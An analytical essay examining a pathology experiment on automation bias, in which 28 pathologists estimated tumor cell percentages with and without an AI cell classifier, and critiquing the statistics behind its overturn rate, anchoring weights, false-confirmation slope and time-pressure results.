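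The participants practiced on three images and had to define tumor cell percentage before they could start. They then estimated it, as a number from 0 to 100, for 20 patches (small areas cut from larger slide images). Two weeks later they estimated it for the same patches with AI. In each round, half of the patches had a ten-second countdown.

The patches came from three public collections of breast and colorectal cancer images. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes the same experiment, reports that the selection deliberately included difficult tissue, such as patches with dead areas, many immune cells, uneven staining or very few tumor cells. The reference answers came from the collections' cell annotations, which at least one expert pathologist had reviewed.

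The model located individual cells, labeled each one as tumor or non-tumor, and calculated the percentage labeled as tumor. Rosbach and colleagues had trained it on a collection that supplied at most five of the 20 study patches, and they had kept those patches out of the training. The model was very accurate on about half of the 20 patches. On the others, its percentages were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

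Rosbach and colleagues first released the paper on automation bias in November 2024 and published it in conference proceedings in 2025. Because of these two versions and the two further analyses, citations dated 2024, 2025 and 2026 may all refer to the same 28 people and 20 patches.

### What the screen showed

In the assisted round, participants saw the patch, which they could zoom into, the model's percentage, and a box for their own estimate. The screen also showed the cell the model had most confidently labeled as tumor and the one it had most confidently labeled as non-tumor. Participants could use a slider to turn on colored dots that marked every detected cell, rust red for tumor cells and teal for the others. After each estimate, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

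The dots made the model's percentage easier to check than if it had been shown alone. A participant who saw teal dots on obvious tumor cells had a good reason to distrust a low percentage. The example cells may have had the opposite effect, because the model's most confident labels could look convincing even on a patch where it had mislabeled many other cells. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have increased trust in the system. Every assisted screen showed both the dots and the examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

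The participants had no clinical history and could not see the rest of the slide. Rosbach and colleagues think this lack of realism may have made the participants less careful than they would be at work.

### The 38 overturned estimates

Rosbach and colleagues counted a negative consultation when a pathologist's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% but the AI's figure and the pathologist's second estimate were both on the wrong side.

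In an invented example, a patch has 800 cells, of which 240 are tumor cells, so the reference answer is 30%. A pathologist working alone estimates 35%, which is on the correct side of 25%. The model mislabels 96 of the tumor cells and displays 18%, which is on the wrong side. Two weeks after the first estimate, the pathologist sees the 18% and enters 22%, which makes this a negative consultation.

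In the 2024 experiment, participants switched to the AI's side of the 25% mark in 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases (5.2%) and turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 38 (6.8%). Rosbach and colleagues round the second figure to 7%.

The switches therefore did slightly more harm than good, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If each of the 67 switches had been equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

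Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them, since they switched only 67 times. That count doesn't show reluctance, because participants could switch to the AI's side only when it disagreed with their first answer about the 25% mark, and the published results do not include the number of such disagreements. With 100 disagreements, 67 switches would be about two thirds, but with 300 they would be fewer than a quarter.

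The count of 67 switches also excludes any cases in which participants moved their estimates to the correct side of the 25% threshold although the AI was wrong, or to the wrong side although it was right. Without those counts, it is unclear whether estimates were on the correct side more or less often with AI than without it.

### Why the average error still fell

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the estimates were from the reference answers, in percentage points.

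| | Average error alone | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without countdown | 13.55 points | 11.74 points |
| With countdown | 15.29 points | 12.23 points |

Across both conditions, the average error fell by a sixth, from about 14.4 points to 12.0, a statistically significant improvement (p < 0.01). The reported test appears to treat each participant's four averages as if they came from different people. That usually makes an improvement harder to detect, so the test probably doesn't overstate the significance of this one.

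The average error can fall while more estimates end up on the wrong side of the 25% threshold, because it measures only how far estimates are from the true percentage. Three invented estimates show how.

| Reference answer | First estimate | AI's figure | Second estimate | Change in error | Side of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 62% | 70% | 15 points smaller | Correct both times |
| 28% | 30% | 20% | 24% | 2 points larger | Correct, then wrong |
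| 30% | 45% | 20% | 24% | 9 points smaller | Correct, then wrong |

The average error in these three cases falls from 14 points to less than 7, but two of the three answers go from correct to wrong. The last case counts as a negative consultation even though the second estimate is much closer to the truth than the first.

The AI's figure was closer to the reference answer than the participant's own first estimate in 297 of the 560 cases and further away in 234, so moving toward it was, on the whole, more likely to improve accuracy than reduce it. These counts don't show which side of the 25% threshold the AI's figure was on. For example, a suggestion of 70% for a patch with 30% tumor cells is inaccurate but counts as correct because both figures are above the threshold.

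In the 38 cases where a correct estimate was overturned, the assisted estimates were 23.6 points from the reference answer on average, about twice the average error of all assisted estimates. Part of this gap comes from how the cases were selected, because for a patch with 50% tumor cells, an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold must be off by more than 25 points. The errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. The published results do not give the error of the first estimates in these cases, so it is unclear how much further from the truth the participants moved.

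Large errors remained common even with AI. According to Rosbach and colleagues, 203 of the 560 assisted estimates were within five points of the reference answer, but 185 were more than 12 points off, and the worst was off by 79.

Which measure matters more depends on how a laboratory uses the estimate. To decide whether a sample meets a test's minimum tumor cell percentage, it needs an estimate on the correct side of that minimum. Other analyses, such as measuring how many copies of a gene a tumor has, depend on the percentage itself, so they benefit from a smaller average error.

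The 7% rate also depends on the 25% threshold. With the 20% minimum in Rice's lung cancer example, all three second estimates in the table would have been correct. Other real estimates might have changed from right to wrong, so the rate at 20% could be higher or lower.

### The 38 cases over smaller denominators

The rate at which participants gave up a correct answer is the 38 divided by the number of cases in which the first estimate was correct and the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues do not report that number, but the design limits what it can be.

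All 28 participants saw the same AI figure for a given patch, so a single patch could produce at most 28 negative consultations. There were more than 28 in total, so the AI must have been on the wrong side of 25% for at least two patches. It was probably on the wrong side for no more than about ten, because it was very accurate on about half of the patches.

The last column of the table assumes that 75% of the first estimates on these patches were correct. That percentage is invented.

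| Patches with a wrong suggestion | Assisted estimates with a wrong suggestion | 38 as a share of these | 38 as a share if 75% of first estimates were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 68% | 90% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% | 45% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% | 30% |
| 8 | 224 | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% | 18% |

Even with ten such patches, participants switched from a correct to a wrong answer in 14% of the cases with a wrong suggestion, twice the published rate. With four patches, they would have switched in about a third of those cases.

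Rosbach and colleagues published the anonymized data and a table describing the patches, which should make it possible to calculate the true rate.

The small number of patches also makes the 7% less certain. The 95% confidence interval would be about 5% to 9% if all 560 estimates were independent, but the same 28 people judged the same 20 patches, and all 38 negative consultations came from the few patches with wrong suggestions. Replacing two or three of those patches could have changed the result considerably.

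### Estimates that might have changed anyway

Some of the 38 estimates might have changed from correct to incorrect even without AI, since people seldom give the same percentage twice. The experiment can't show how many, because it had no comparison group that worked without AI in both rounds.

The expected number of changes depends on how close the patches were to 25%. Suppose a patch has 32% tumor cells and a pathologist's estimates vary randomly around 32%, with a standard deviation of ten points. About 76% of the estimates will be on the correct side of 25%. Even without AI, the chance of a correct estimate followed by a wrong one is 0.76 × 0.24, or about 18%. For a patch with 50% tumor cells, the chance is below 1%.

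If the AI had been wrong on five patches of the first type, random variation alone would have produced about 26 changes from correct to wrong among the 140 pairs of estimates, compared with about one for five patches of the second type. These figures are illustrative, and a pathologist who consistently guesses high or low would switch between correct and wrong estimates less often than they suggest.

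Patches close to 25% are probably overrepresented among those with a wrong suggestion, since even a small model error can put the suggested figure on the wrong side. Pathologists are also most likely to change sides on these patches even without a suggestion, so random variation could account for a substantial share of the 38.

The published data allow a partial check. On the patches where the AI was wrong, the 38 changes from correct to wrong could be compared with the number of changes from wrong to correct. Random variation should produce about as many of each. If there were 35 changes to correct answers, the wrong suggestions probably had little effect on how often participants were right. If there were only five, the suggestions probably caused most of the harm.

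This check would not rule out other differences between the two rounds, such as practice or fatigue. Studies of this kind often use the same fixed order. In *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023) also had 69 pathologists estimate ten regions alone and then with AI. Rosbach and colleagues reused the colorectal cancer images from that study.

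The fall in average error is better supported than the 7% overturn rate. Random variation adds to the errors in both rounds, so it should not make the second round more accurate. Practice might, but Rosbach and colleagues mention no feedback between the rounds, and people have less chance to improve if they never learn the correct answers.

Rosbach and colleagues had predicted that AI would lead to new errors, and they considered the prediction confirmed, describing the errors as "unlikely to occur without system input." They based this on the count alone, without a statistical test. Random variation would almost certainly have produced some apparent negative consultations, so finding some is not enough to confirm the prediction. They list the small sample and the artificial task among the limitations, but not the missing comparison group.

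There is better evidence that the AI influenced the estimates in general, because they tended to move toward its figure. But that doesn't show how many of the 38 overturned estimates would have stayed on the correct side without the AI.

The 7% rate also leaves out some of the harm from bad advice. If a patch has 30% tumor cells and the AI displays 80%, a participant might raise their estimate from 35% to 60%. Their error grows from 5 points to 30, but the case isn't counted because every figure is above the 25% threshold. So the published rate may understate how often the AI made estimates worse, even if it overstates how often the AI caused people to cross the threshold.

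### No patients received these answers

The participants judged images from public research collections in an online experiment, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. Casu (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the 7% as "a figure that represents real patients receiving wrong answers" in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, an article in the trade magazine The Pathologist. Casu is the chief medical officer of a company that develops AI software for pathology.

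Casu presents the sentence as a quotation from a "report," directly after discussing a 2010 review of automation bias. That review can't be the source, because it appeared 14 years before the experiment.

The article also gives the wrong denominator. Casu writes that pathologists abandoned a correct answer in 7 of every 100 cases in which they had initially been right, but the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those that were wrong from the start. If 80% of the first estimates had been correct, the 38 cases would be 8.5% of those. Casu also refers to whole-slide images, but participants judged small patches.

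Casu calls the 7% a patient safety number and mentions missed cancers and incorrect staging, but the participants only estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue that researchers had already annotated. The risk to patients depends on how often a laboratory's own software puts a sample on the wrong side of a test's minimum tumor cell percentage, how often the pathologist accepts that figure, and how often the mistake changes the treatment. It also depends on the direction of the error, since overestimates are usually more dangerous, and the published results do not show how many of the 38 were overestimates.

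## How far estimates moved toward the AI: analyses of 2025 and 2026

The count of 38 overturned estimates covers only changes that crossed the 25% mark. Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the estimates moved, in a 2025 conference paper on false confirmation and a 2026 paper on anchoring. Both reanalyze the tumor cell percentage experiment, so they can't confirm each other as two separate experiments could.

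On average, the assisted estimates lay roughly halfway between the participant's first estimate and the AI's value. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as bias, but moving about halfway may have been a sensible use of the AI. The statistics could also be quite similar even if many participants had ignored the AI.

### Weight of advice and the reliance score

Psychologists who study advice usually ask someone for an estimate, show them another estimate, and ask again. The most common measure is the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covered:

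weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's value − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the reader kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means the reader adopted the AI's value. The weight is unstable when the first estimate and the AI's value are close. If a reader first says 20, the AI displays 21 and the reader ends at 25, the weight is 5. If the AI also displays 20, the formula divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles this in one of its summaries by dropping every case with a gap of less than five units, then setting any remaining weight below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

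Rosbach and colleagues used a reliance score instead:

reliance score = |final − first| / (|final − AI's value| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, ignoring its direction. The score is undefined only when all three numbers are the same, so the researchers left out 11 of the 560 estimates in the 2026 analysis. The 2025 paper uses the same formula under the name "JAS value", after the judge-advisor system, the standard set-up for advice experiments.

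Suppose a reader first estimates 20% and the AI displays 40%.

| Final estimate | What the reader did | Weight of advice | Reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Moved halfway to the AI's value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | Went past the AI's value | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10% | Moved away from the AI's value | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The two measures agree when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the AI's value, and differ when it falls outside that range. The reader who ended at 10% moved away from the advice but has a reliance score of 0.25, the same as a reader who moved from 20% to 25%. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be ambiguous in this way.

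Random variation also raises the score. Suppose a reader ignores the AI and gives a second estimate that is equally likely to be ten points above or below the first. If the AI's value is 20 points from the first estimate, the reliance score is 0.5 when the second estimate moves toward the AI's value and 0.25 when it moves away, for an average of 0.375. If the AI's value is only four points away, the average is 0.52. The published average over the 549 usable estimates is 0.51, which is therefore weak evidence that anyone used the AI.

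### The 2026 anchoring model

Rosbach and colleagues did not rely on the score alone. They also fitted a regression that predicts the assisted estimate from the other two numbers:

assisted estimate = constant + b₁ × first estimate + b₂ × AI's value

The model accounts for some participants generally guessing higher or lower than others. Across all 560 estimates, the weight on the first estimate (b₁) was 0.55 and the weight on the AI's value (b₂) was 0.44, both with p < 0.001. For a first estimate of 20% and an AI value of 40%, these weights give a final estimate of about 29%, before adding the constant.

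Regression weights are an established way to study advice taking. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) recommend them for anchoring too in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*. Unlike the reliance score, the weights reflect the direction in which an estimate moves, so a reader who moves away from the AI lowers the AI's weight.

Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with earlier research, in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average. They also cite an average weight of 0.45 for advice from algorithms, and 0.54 for general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk. They conclude that the pathologists anchored more strongly than the 30% average.

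The comparison is loose because people in the standard advice experiment get the advice right after giving their first estimate, and many keep that estimate. Participants in the pathology experiment had given their first estimate two weeks earlier and had to judge the patch afresh with the AI's value already on the screen. To keep their first estimate, they would have had to remember it or arrive at it again.

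### When half is a sensible weight

Excluding ties, the AI's value was closer to the reference answer than the participant's first estimate was in 297 of 531 cases (56%), so it carried information about the answer. In classic anchoring experiments, by contrast, the number people see is unrelated to the question, so any pull toward it is a mistake.

How much weight should a reader give it? Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best answer for two estimates whose errors are independent and centered on the truth:

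best weight on the AI = reader's error variance / (reader's error variance + AI's error variance)

The best weight on the AI's estimate is 50% if the reader and the AI have the same error variance (average squared error), and 75% if the reader's is three times the AI's. By this formula, a weight of 44% would be best if the AI's typical error were about 13% larger than the reader's.

The count of 297 cases does not show whether that was so, because it measures how often the AI was closer, not how much closer it was. A few very large errors by the AI would lower the ideal weight on its estimates. But Bednarik and Schultze also find that simple averaging works best when two estimators are similarly accurate or when it is hard to tell which is better. Participants who had no record of the AI's performance therefore had good reason to move about halfway toward its estimate.

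Evidence of bias therefore has to come from how participants treated the AI when it was wrong, not from the weight of 0.44 over all patches. A perfectly informed participant would have given the AI nearly full weight on patches where it was very accurate and almost none where it made large errors. The colored dots gave participants some way to tell these patches apart.

Rosbach and colleagues fitted the model separately to two groups of cases. The AI's weight was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.80) when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 (0.22 to 0.37) when it was further away. They conclude that participants gave poor advice less weight but could not disregard it completely.

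The conclusion is plausible, but dividing the cases this way could produce much of the difference on its own. Whether the AI was closer to the truth depends on the participant's first error as well as the AI's. For example, a patch might have 40% tumor cells, the AI might display 48%, and a reader who ignores the AI might give estimates that average 40%. If the reader's first estimate happens to be 25%, the AI counts as closer, and the next estimate will on average be 40%, which is 65% of the way from 25% to the AI's 48%. If the first estimate happens to be 42%, the AI counts as further away, and the next estimate will on average be slightly further from the AI's than the first was.

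This reader seems to follow good advice and resist bad advice, even though the AI showed the same number both times and did not influence the reader. Grouping the 20 patches by the size of the AI's error would avoid this problem, because that error does not depend on the reader's luck.

### Weights that appear without any influence

The same difficulty affects the main result of 0.44. Readers and the AI are estimating the same quantity, so both tend to give high values to patches with many tumor cells. When a reader's first estimate is too low by chance, the next one will probably be higher, and so closer to any reasonably accurate AI value, even if the reader never sees that value. A regression then gives the AI's value a positive weight because it helps to predict the reader's next estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that regression weights are difficult to interpret when the person and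 the adviser have the same information, but still treat the positive weight as evidence of anchoring.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. It assumes that the reference answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and that the errors of the readers and the AI are independent, each with a standard deviation of 18 points. That figure matches the readers' average unaided error of about 14.4 points in the experiment, but is only an assumption for the AI. The last two columns of the table give the AI's weight in the regression for hypothetical readers who never look at its output. Their errors are new each time in one column, while in the other half of the error variance repeats, because a reader who overestimates a certain kind of tissue tends to do so again.

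| AI's weight | Published | Readers ignore the AI, errors all random | Readers ignore the AI, half of the error variance repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All estimates | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| AI closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| AI further from the truth than the first estimate | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

If the readers' errors were entirely random, the regression would give nearly the published weight of 0.44 even if the AI had no influence. That is an extreme case, since real pathologists surely have some consistent habits. The more consistent they are, the more of the 0.44 must come from the AI. The published p-values do not settle whether the AI influenced the readers, because they test the AI's weight against zero, and even readers who ignore the AI should have a weight above zero.

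The 0.30 is the only published weight well above the values in both invented columns, so participants may have given some weight to poor advice. This is weak evidence, because the calculation assumes that readers' errors are unrelated to the AI's, and real readers may misjudge the same patches as the AI.

The average error fell by about a sixth, which random variation does not explain, and this is better evidence that participants used the AI. If the AI's errors were as large as the participants' and independent of them, a true weight of 0.44 would have reduced the average error by about 29%, and a true weight of about 0.2 would have been enough to reduce it by a sixth. But if participants and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, following the AI would have helped less, and the true weight could have been higher than 0.2.

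The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. The AI gave one value per patch, so the 560 estimates were based on at most 20 different AI values, and all 28 participants faced the same difficulties with each patch. The model accounts for differences between participants but not between patches. Rebholz (2023) describes a version in which the weight on advice can vary by both person and task. With only 20 patches, that version would probably produce much wider intervals.

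### False confirmation

The 2025 paper concerns false confirmation, in which a wrong suggestion strengthens a mistake the pathologist has already made. Such cases never count as negative consultations, but they matter because a laboratory may treat the AI as a second opinion, which is of little use if it repeats the pathologist's error. The AI's agreement may even discourage the pathologist from looking again.

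Rosbach and colleagues take their definition of false confirmation from a study by Rosenbacke, in which doctors judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the doctors revised a wrong decision when the AI agreed with it, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors. *AI and XAI second opinion* (2025), an ethics paper, uses simulations to argue that false confirmation is likely to be common in clinical practice.

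It is easy to see whether the AI repeats a reader's mistaken diagnosis, but with percentages the researchers had to decide how close the AI's value must be to the reader's to count as agreement. They then had to find out whether close values had more influence than distant ones. They did this in two steps.

### Why the slope of 0.61 proves little

Rosbach and colleagues first selected the assisted estimates that were more than five points from the reference answer. From these, they kept the 216 cases in which the first estimate, the AI's value and the assisted estimate were all too high or all too low. They then tested whether participants ended up closer to the AI's value when it had been closer to their first estimate. The regression slope was 0.61 (p < 0.001), which they interpreted as a sign of confirmation bias.

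A reader who gives all advice the same weight would also produce this pattern, because their final estimate is closer to the AI's value whenever their first estimate was. For example, someone who always moves 40% of the way toward the AI's value ends up 6 points from it after starting 10 points away, and 24 points from it after starting 40 points away. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) also notes that, in experiments with model predictions, a final answer near the model's can follow either a large revision or a first answer that was already close.

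Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that participants who gave the AI a fixed weight, or none, might have produced the same result. Their appendix contains further evidence that the slope has little to do with reinforced mistakes. The slope was 0.52 among the 203 assisted estimates within five points of the reference answer, where there was hardly any mistake to reinforce, and 0.49 among the 185 with the largest errors.

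The slope also appears to have the wrong sign, given how the paper describes the variables. The outcome is the assisted estimate minus the AI's value, and the predictor is the AI's value minus the first estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI value of 40%, and revises to 30%, the outcome is −10 and the predictor is +20. The two have opposite signs whenever someone moves only part of the way toward the AI, so the slope should be negative.

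Taken literally, a slope of +0.61 would mean that participants typically went well past the AI's value. With a first estimate of 20% and an AI value of 40%, the printed equation gives a final estimate of about 52%. That is hard to reconcile with the weights of around one half elsewhere in the two papers. The researchers probably calculated one of the two differences in the reverse of the order they describe. If so, the positive coefficient that Rosbach and colleagues report again in the abstract of the published conference version has the correct sign.

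If so, a slope of 0.61 means that the assisted estimates kept 61% of their original distance from the AI's value, giving an AI weight of about 0.39. The correction doesn't affect the main objection, since a fixed weight of 0.39 would produce the same slope.

### Near and far suggestions

In the second step, Rosbach and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They took cases in which both the first and the assisted estimate were more than five points off, split them at the median distance between the first estimate and the AI's value (15 points), and fitted the weighting model to each group.

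| | AI's value near the first estimate (15 points or less) | AI's value far from the first estimate (more than 15 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the AI's value (standard error) | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Weight on the first estimate (standard error) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Average reliance score | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

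Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants gave more weight to the AI when it repeated their own mistake, and felt more confident about the result. But they did not test whether the two AI weights differ. The difference is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.18 assuming the two groups are independent. The 95% confidence interval is then about −0.18 to 0.52, so the data are compatible with no difference, or even a somewhat lower weight for nearby advice.

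The estimate for the near group is so imprecise partly because, by definition, the first estimate and the AI's value are never more than 15 points apart in that group. This makes them almost the same predictor, so a regression has difficulty separating their effects.

The researchers also selected the near cases partly by the final answer, and used different rules for the two groups. In the near group, the AI's value also had to be more than five points off, and the first estimate, the AI's value and the assisted estimate all had to err in the same direction. Suppose the reference answer is 30%, the first estimate is 42% and the AI displays 45%. A participant who then answers 44% is included. One who answers 33% is excluded because that is within five points of the reference answer, and one who answers 24% is excluded because that error is in the other direction. The rules therefore exclude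 participants whose final answers no longer shared the AI's error, and those answers would be evidence against false confirmation.

The far group has the opposite problem, because the AI's value did not have to be wrong. Suppose the reference answer is 30%, the first estimate is 50% and the AI displays 28%. A participant who follows the AI and answers 31% is excluded because the answer is nearly correct, while one who largely ignores the AI and answers 45% is kept. This probably makes the AI look less influential in the far group than it was. The published results do not show how much of the gap between 0.60 and 0.43 comes from these rules.

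The reliance scores add little, because random variation raises the score most when the AI's value is close to the reader's. The reader in the earlier example, who ignored the AI and varied by ten points, would average 0.52 when the AI's value was four points away and 0.375 when it was 20 points away. The published difference, 0.55 against 0.49, is smaller than the difference random variation alone produces in that example.

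Other research on advice suggests the opposite. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people made estimates, such as the number of calories in food, and then saw advice that differed from their answers by set amounts. People gave very close advice less weight than moderately distant advice, mainly because they often kept their first answer when the advice was close to it. In the fifth experiment, they ignored the closest advice about 80% of the time and more distant advice about 40% of the time. Pathologists with a two-week gap between estimates may behave differently, since they could not leave a first answer in place.

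The confidence result does agree with that research. Schultze and colleagues found that advice close to people's own estimates raised their confidence the most, even when they did not change those estimates. This can be rational, because agreement between two independent estimates is usually a reason to trust both. But it is dangerous when the reader and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, as they may on ambiguous tissue.

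Participants may have been more confident in the near cases (3.87 versus 3.24) because the patches were clearer, rather than because the AI agreed with them. Participants also rated their confidence in the first round, so the researchers could have compared how much it changed in each group.

### What a repeat reading without AI would settle

Researchers could answer most of these objections by adding the comparison group that the experiment lacked, which would estimate the same patches twice without AI. They could then fit the same regression to that group's estimates, with the AI's values as a predictor. Any weight on those values would come from random variation and from the true values that both the AI and the pathologists were estimating, since the AI could not have influenced this group.

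That weight would also make it possible to correct the published one. If readers with AI combine a fresh estimate of their own with the AI's value, the true weight is

(weight with AI − weight without AI) / (1 − weight without AI).

If the comparison weight were 0.21, as for the invented readers with partly repeated errors, the published weight of 0.44 would correspond to a true weight of about 0.29. If the comparison weight were 0.42, the true weight would be only about 0.03.

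The same group would help with false confirmation, because researchers could apply the selection rules for near and far cases to its answers. If the AI's weight were again higher for the near cases, the selection rules would be producing the difference. If the group were also more confident about the near cases, the patches themselves would explain at least part of the confidence gap.

Researchers could partly check this with the existing data by comparing, for each patch, the average of the 28 first estimates with the average of the 28 assisted ones. Individual errors largely cancel out in an average, so the two averages should be close if participants ignored the AI. If participants averaged 35% alone and 43% after the AI displayed 55%, the group would have moved 40% of the way to the AI's value. Practice between the rounds could also shift the average, but there is no obvious reason for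 that shift to be toward the AI's value on patches where the AI was wrong.

New experiments could also reduce random variation between the two judgments by showing the AI's answer immediately after the first judgment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues that did this for some cases. When the AI's answer was deliberately wrong, radiologists revised a correct first impression toward it in 61 of 180 cases.

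Varying the AI's value at random would be even more direct. If half of the participants saw 30% for a patch and the other half saw 50%, the difference between the groups' average answers, divided by 20 percentage points, would be the weight they gave the AI. The true percentage would be the same for both groups, so it could not cause this difference.

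## Time pressure, experience and confidence

Rosbach and colleagues also compared estimates of tumor cell percentage made with and without the ten-second countdown, and examined how reliance on the AI related to the pathologists' experience and confidence. Under the countdown, estimates moved somewhat further toward the AI's value, but participants did not overturn correct estimates more often. Less experienced participants had higher reliance scores. Less consistent estimates, rather than greater trust in the AI, could explain part of both differences.

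### The ten-second countdown

Because a hurried pathologist has less time to check a suggestion, Rosbach and colleagues predicted that the countdown would make negative consultations more frequent and more severe, and would strengthen anchoring and false confirmation.

To choose the time limit, Rosbach and colleagues used the keystroke-level model, which estimates how long a computer task takes from the hand movements and mental steps it requires. The model's estimate was a minimum of about seven seconds per patch. Pilot participants found that too short, so the researchers chose ten seconds, the fastest pilot participant's average time.

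A countdown bar at the top of the page shrank and turned from mint to pink. After three quarters of the time, the patch blurred, and so did the AI's output in the assisted round. Participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended, so everyone rated every patch.

The blurring probably made participants rely more on the AI's percentage and less on their own judgment. A number is quick to read and easy to remember, but comparing the colored dots with the cells beneath them takes time and a sharp image.

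Still, the countdown seems to have put only fairly mild pressure on participants. It raised the average unaided error by less than two points, an increase that is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.045; a two-sided test would give about 0.09). An analysis of all four conditions together found no significant effect of time pressure on accuracy (p = 0.19). The papers don't report how long participants took, so we can't tell how many would have needed more than ten seconds.

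Time pressure at work also differs from the study's countdown. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, it comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one. A pathologist with many slides to read can hurry through the easy ones and save time for a difficult one, which the countdown did not allow.

### Conflicting results from earlier research

According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2008 study led by Stephen Rice found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey found that they relied on it less.

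A later experiment by Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), reported in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, supports the first result. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

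The evidence for the opposite effect is less clear. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter time hurt performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time hurt performance only without the aid. The abstract describes these effects on performance but does not mention lower reliance.

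The timing of the AI's advice may matter in pathology too. In the assisted round, Rosbach and colleagues showed the AI's percentage together with the patch. This is closer to the setup in which the luggage aid gave no protection against time pressure.

Another luggage experiment suggests why results vary. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds per bag. The shorter limit lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, but the researchers found no evidence that it made people depend more on the aid. The aid was right 85% of the time, compared with 88.3% for participants working without it, so participants had little reason to defer to it. Rieger and colleagues also note that the studies by Rice's group used much stronger time pressure.

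The experiment most like the pathology one was published later, in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). In it, 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and said whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and answered again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

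Participants changed their decision in 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and in 14.8% after seeing them for ten. Their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to switch. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the system more.

When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% relative to its unaided level in the two-second condition, 45% in the five-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition. The differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors per condition, too few to rule out an effect of time pressure.

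### What changed under the countdown

The pathology experiment produced a similar mixture of greater reliance and no visible increase in accepted errors.

| | Without countdown | With countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error of those 19 estimates | 19.42 points | 27.79 points |
| Weight on the AI's value | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight on the first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
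| Average reliance score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| False confirmation slope | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average confidence with AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 3.63 |

The reliance scores come from the 2026 paper. The two earlier papers give 0.49 and 0.55, probably because they included the 11 estimates for which the score is undefined.

The identical counts of 19 are weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference. Even if the cases were independent, these counts would be compatible with a rate under the countdown anywhere from about half to nearly double the rate without it. Rosbach and colleagues say they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

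If the countdown made first estimates less accurate, wrong suggestions could overturn fewer correct ones, so the same number of overturned estimates would be a larger share. For example, 19 overturned estimates would be 32% of 60 correct first estimates, but 38% of 50. The papers do not report how many correct first estimates were followed by a wrong suggestion in either condition.

### One shift, measured three ways

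The AI's weight, the reliance score and the false confirmation slope largely reflect the same movement toward the AI's value. Rosbach and colleagues, however, interpret the higher weight and score as stronger anchoring, and the lower slope as weaker confirmation bias.

With the apparent sign error in the 2025 paper corrected, the slope equals one minus the weight given to the AI. Slopes of 0.65 and 0.56 therefore correspond to AI weights of 0.35 and 0.44, a rise of 0.09 in the cases selected for that analysis. Across all cases, the weight rose by 0.07, and the reliance score rose by 0.06. If people move further toward the AI under time pressure, the slope has to fall, whether or not they still favor advice that repeats their own mistakes.

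Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias may overshadow confirmation bias when time is short, partly because hurried participants were less confident. But their average confidence was only 0.02 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers did not repeat their comparison of near and far suggestions within each time condition, which would have tested the idea more directly.

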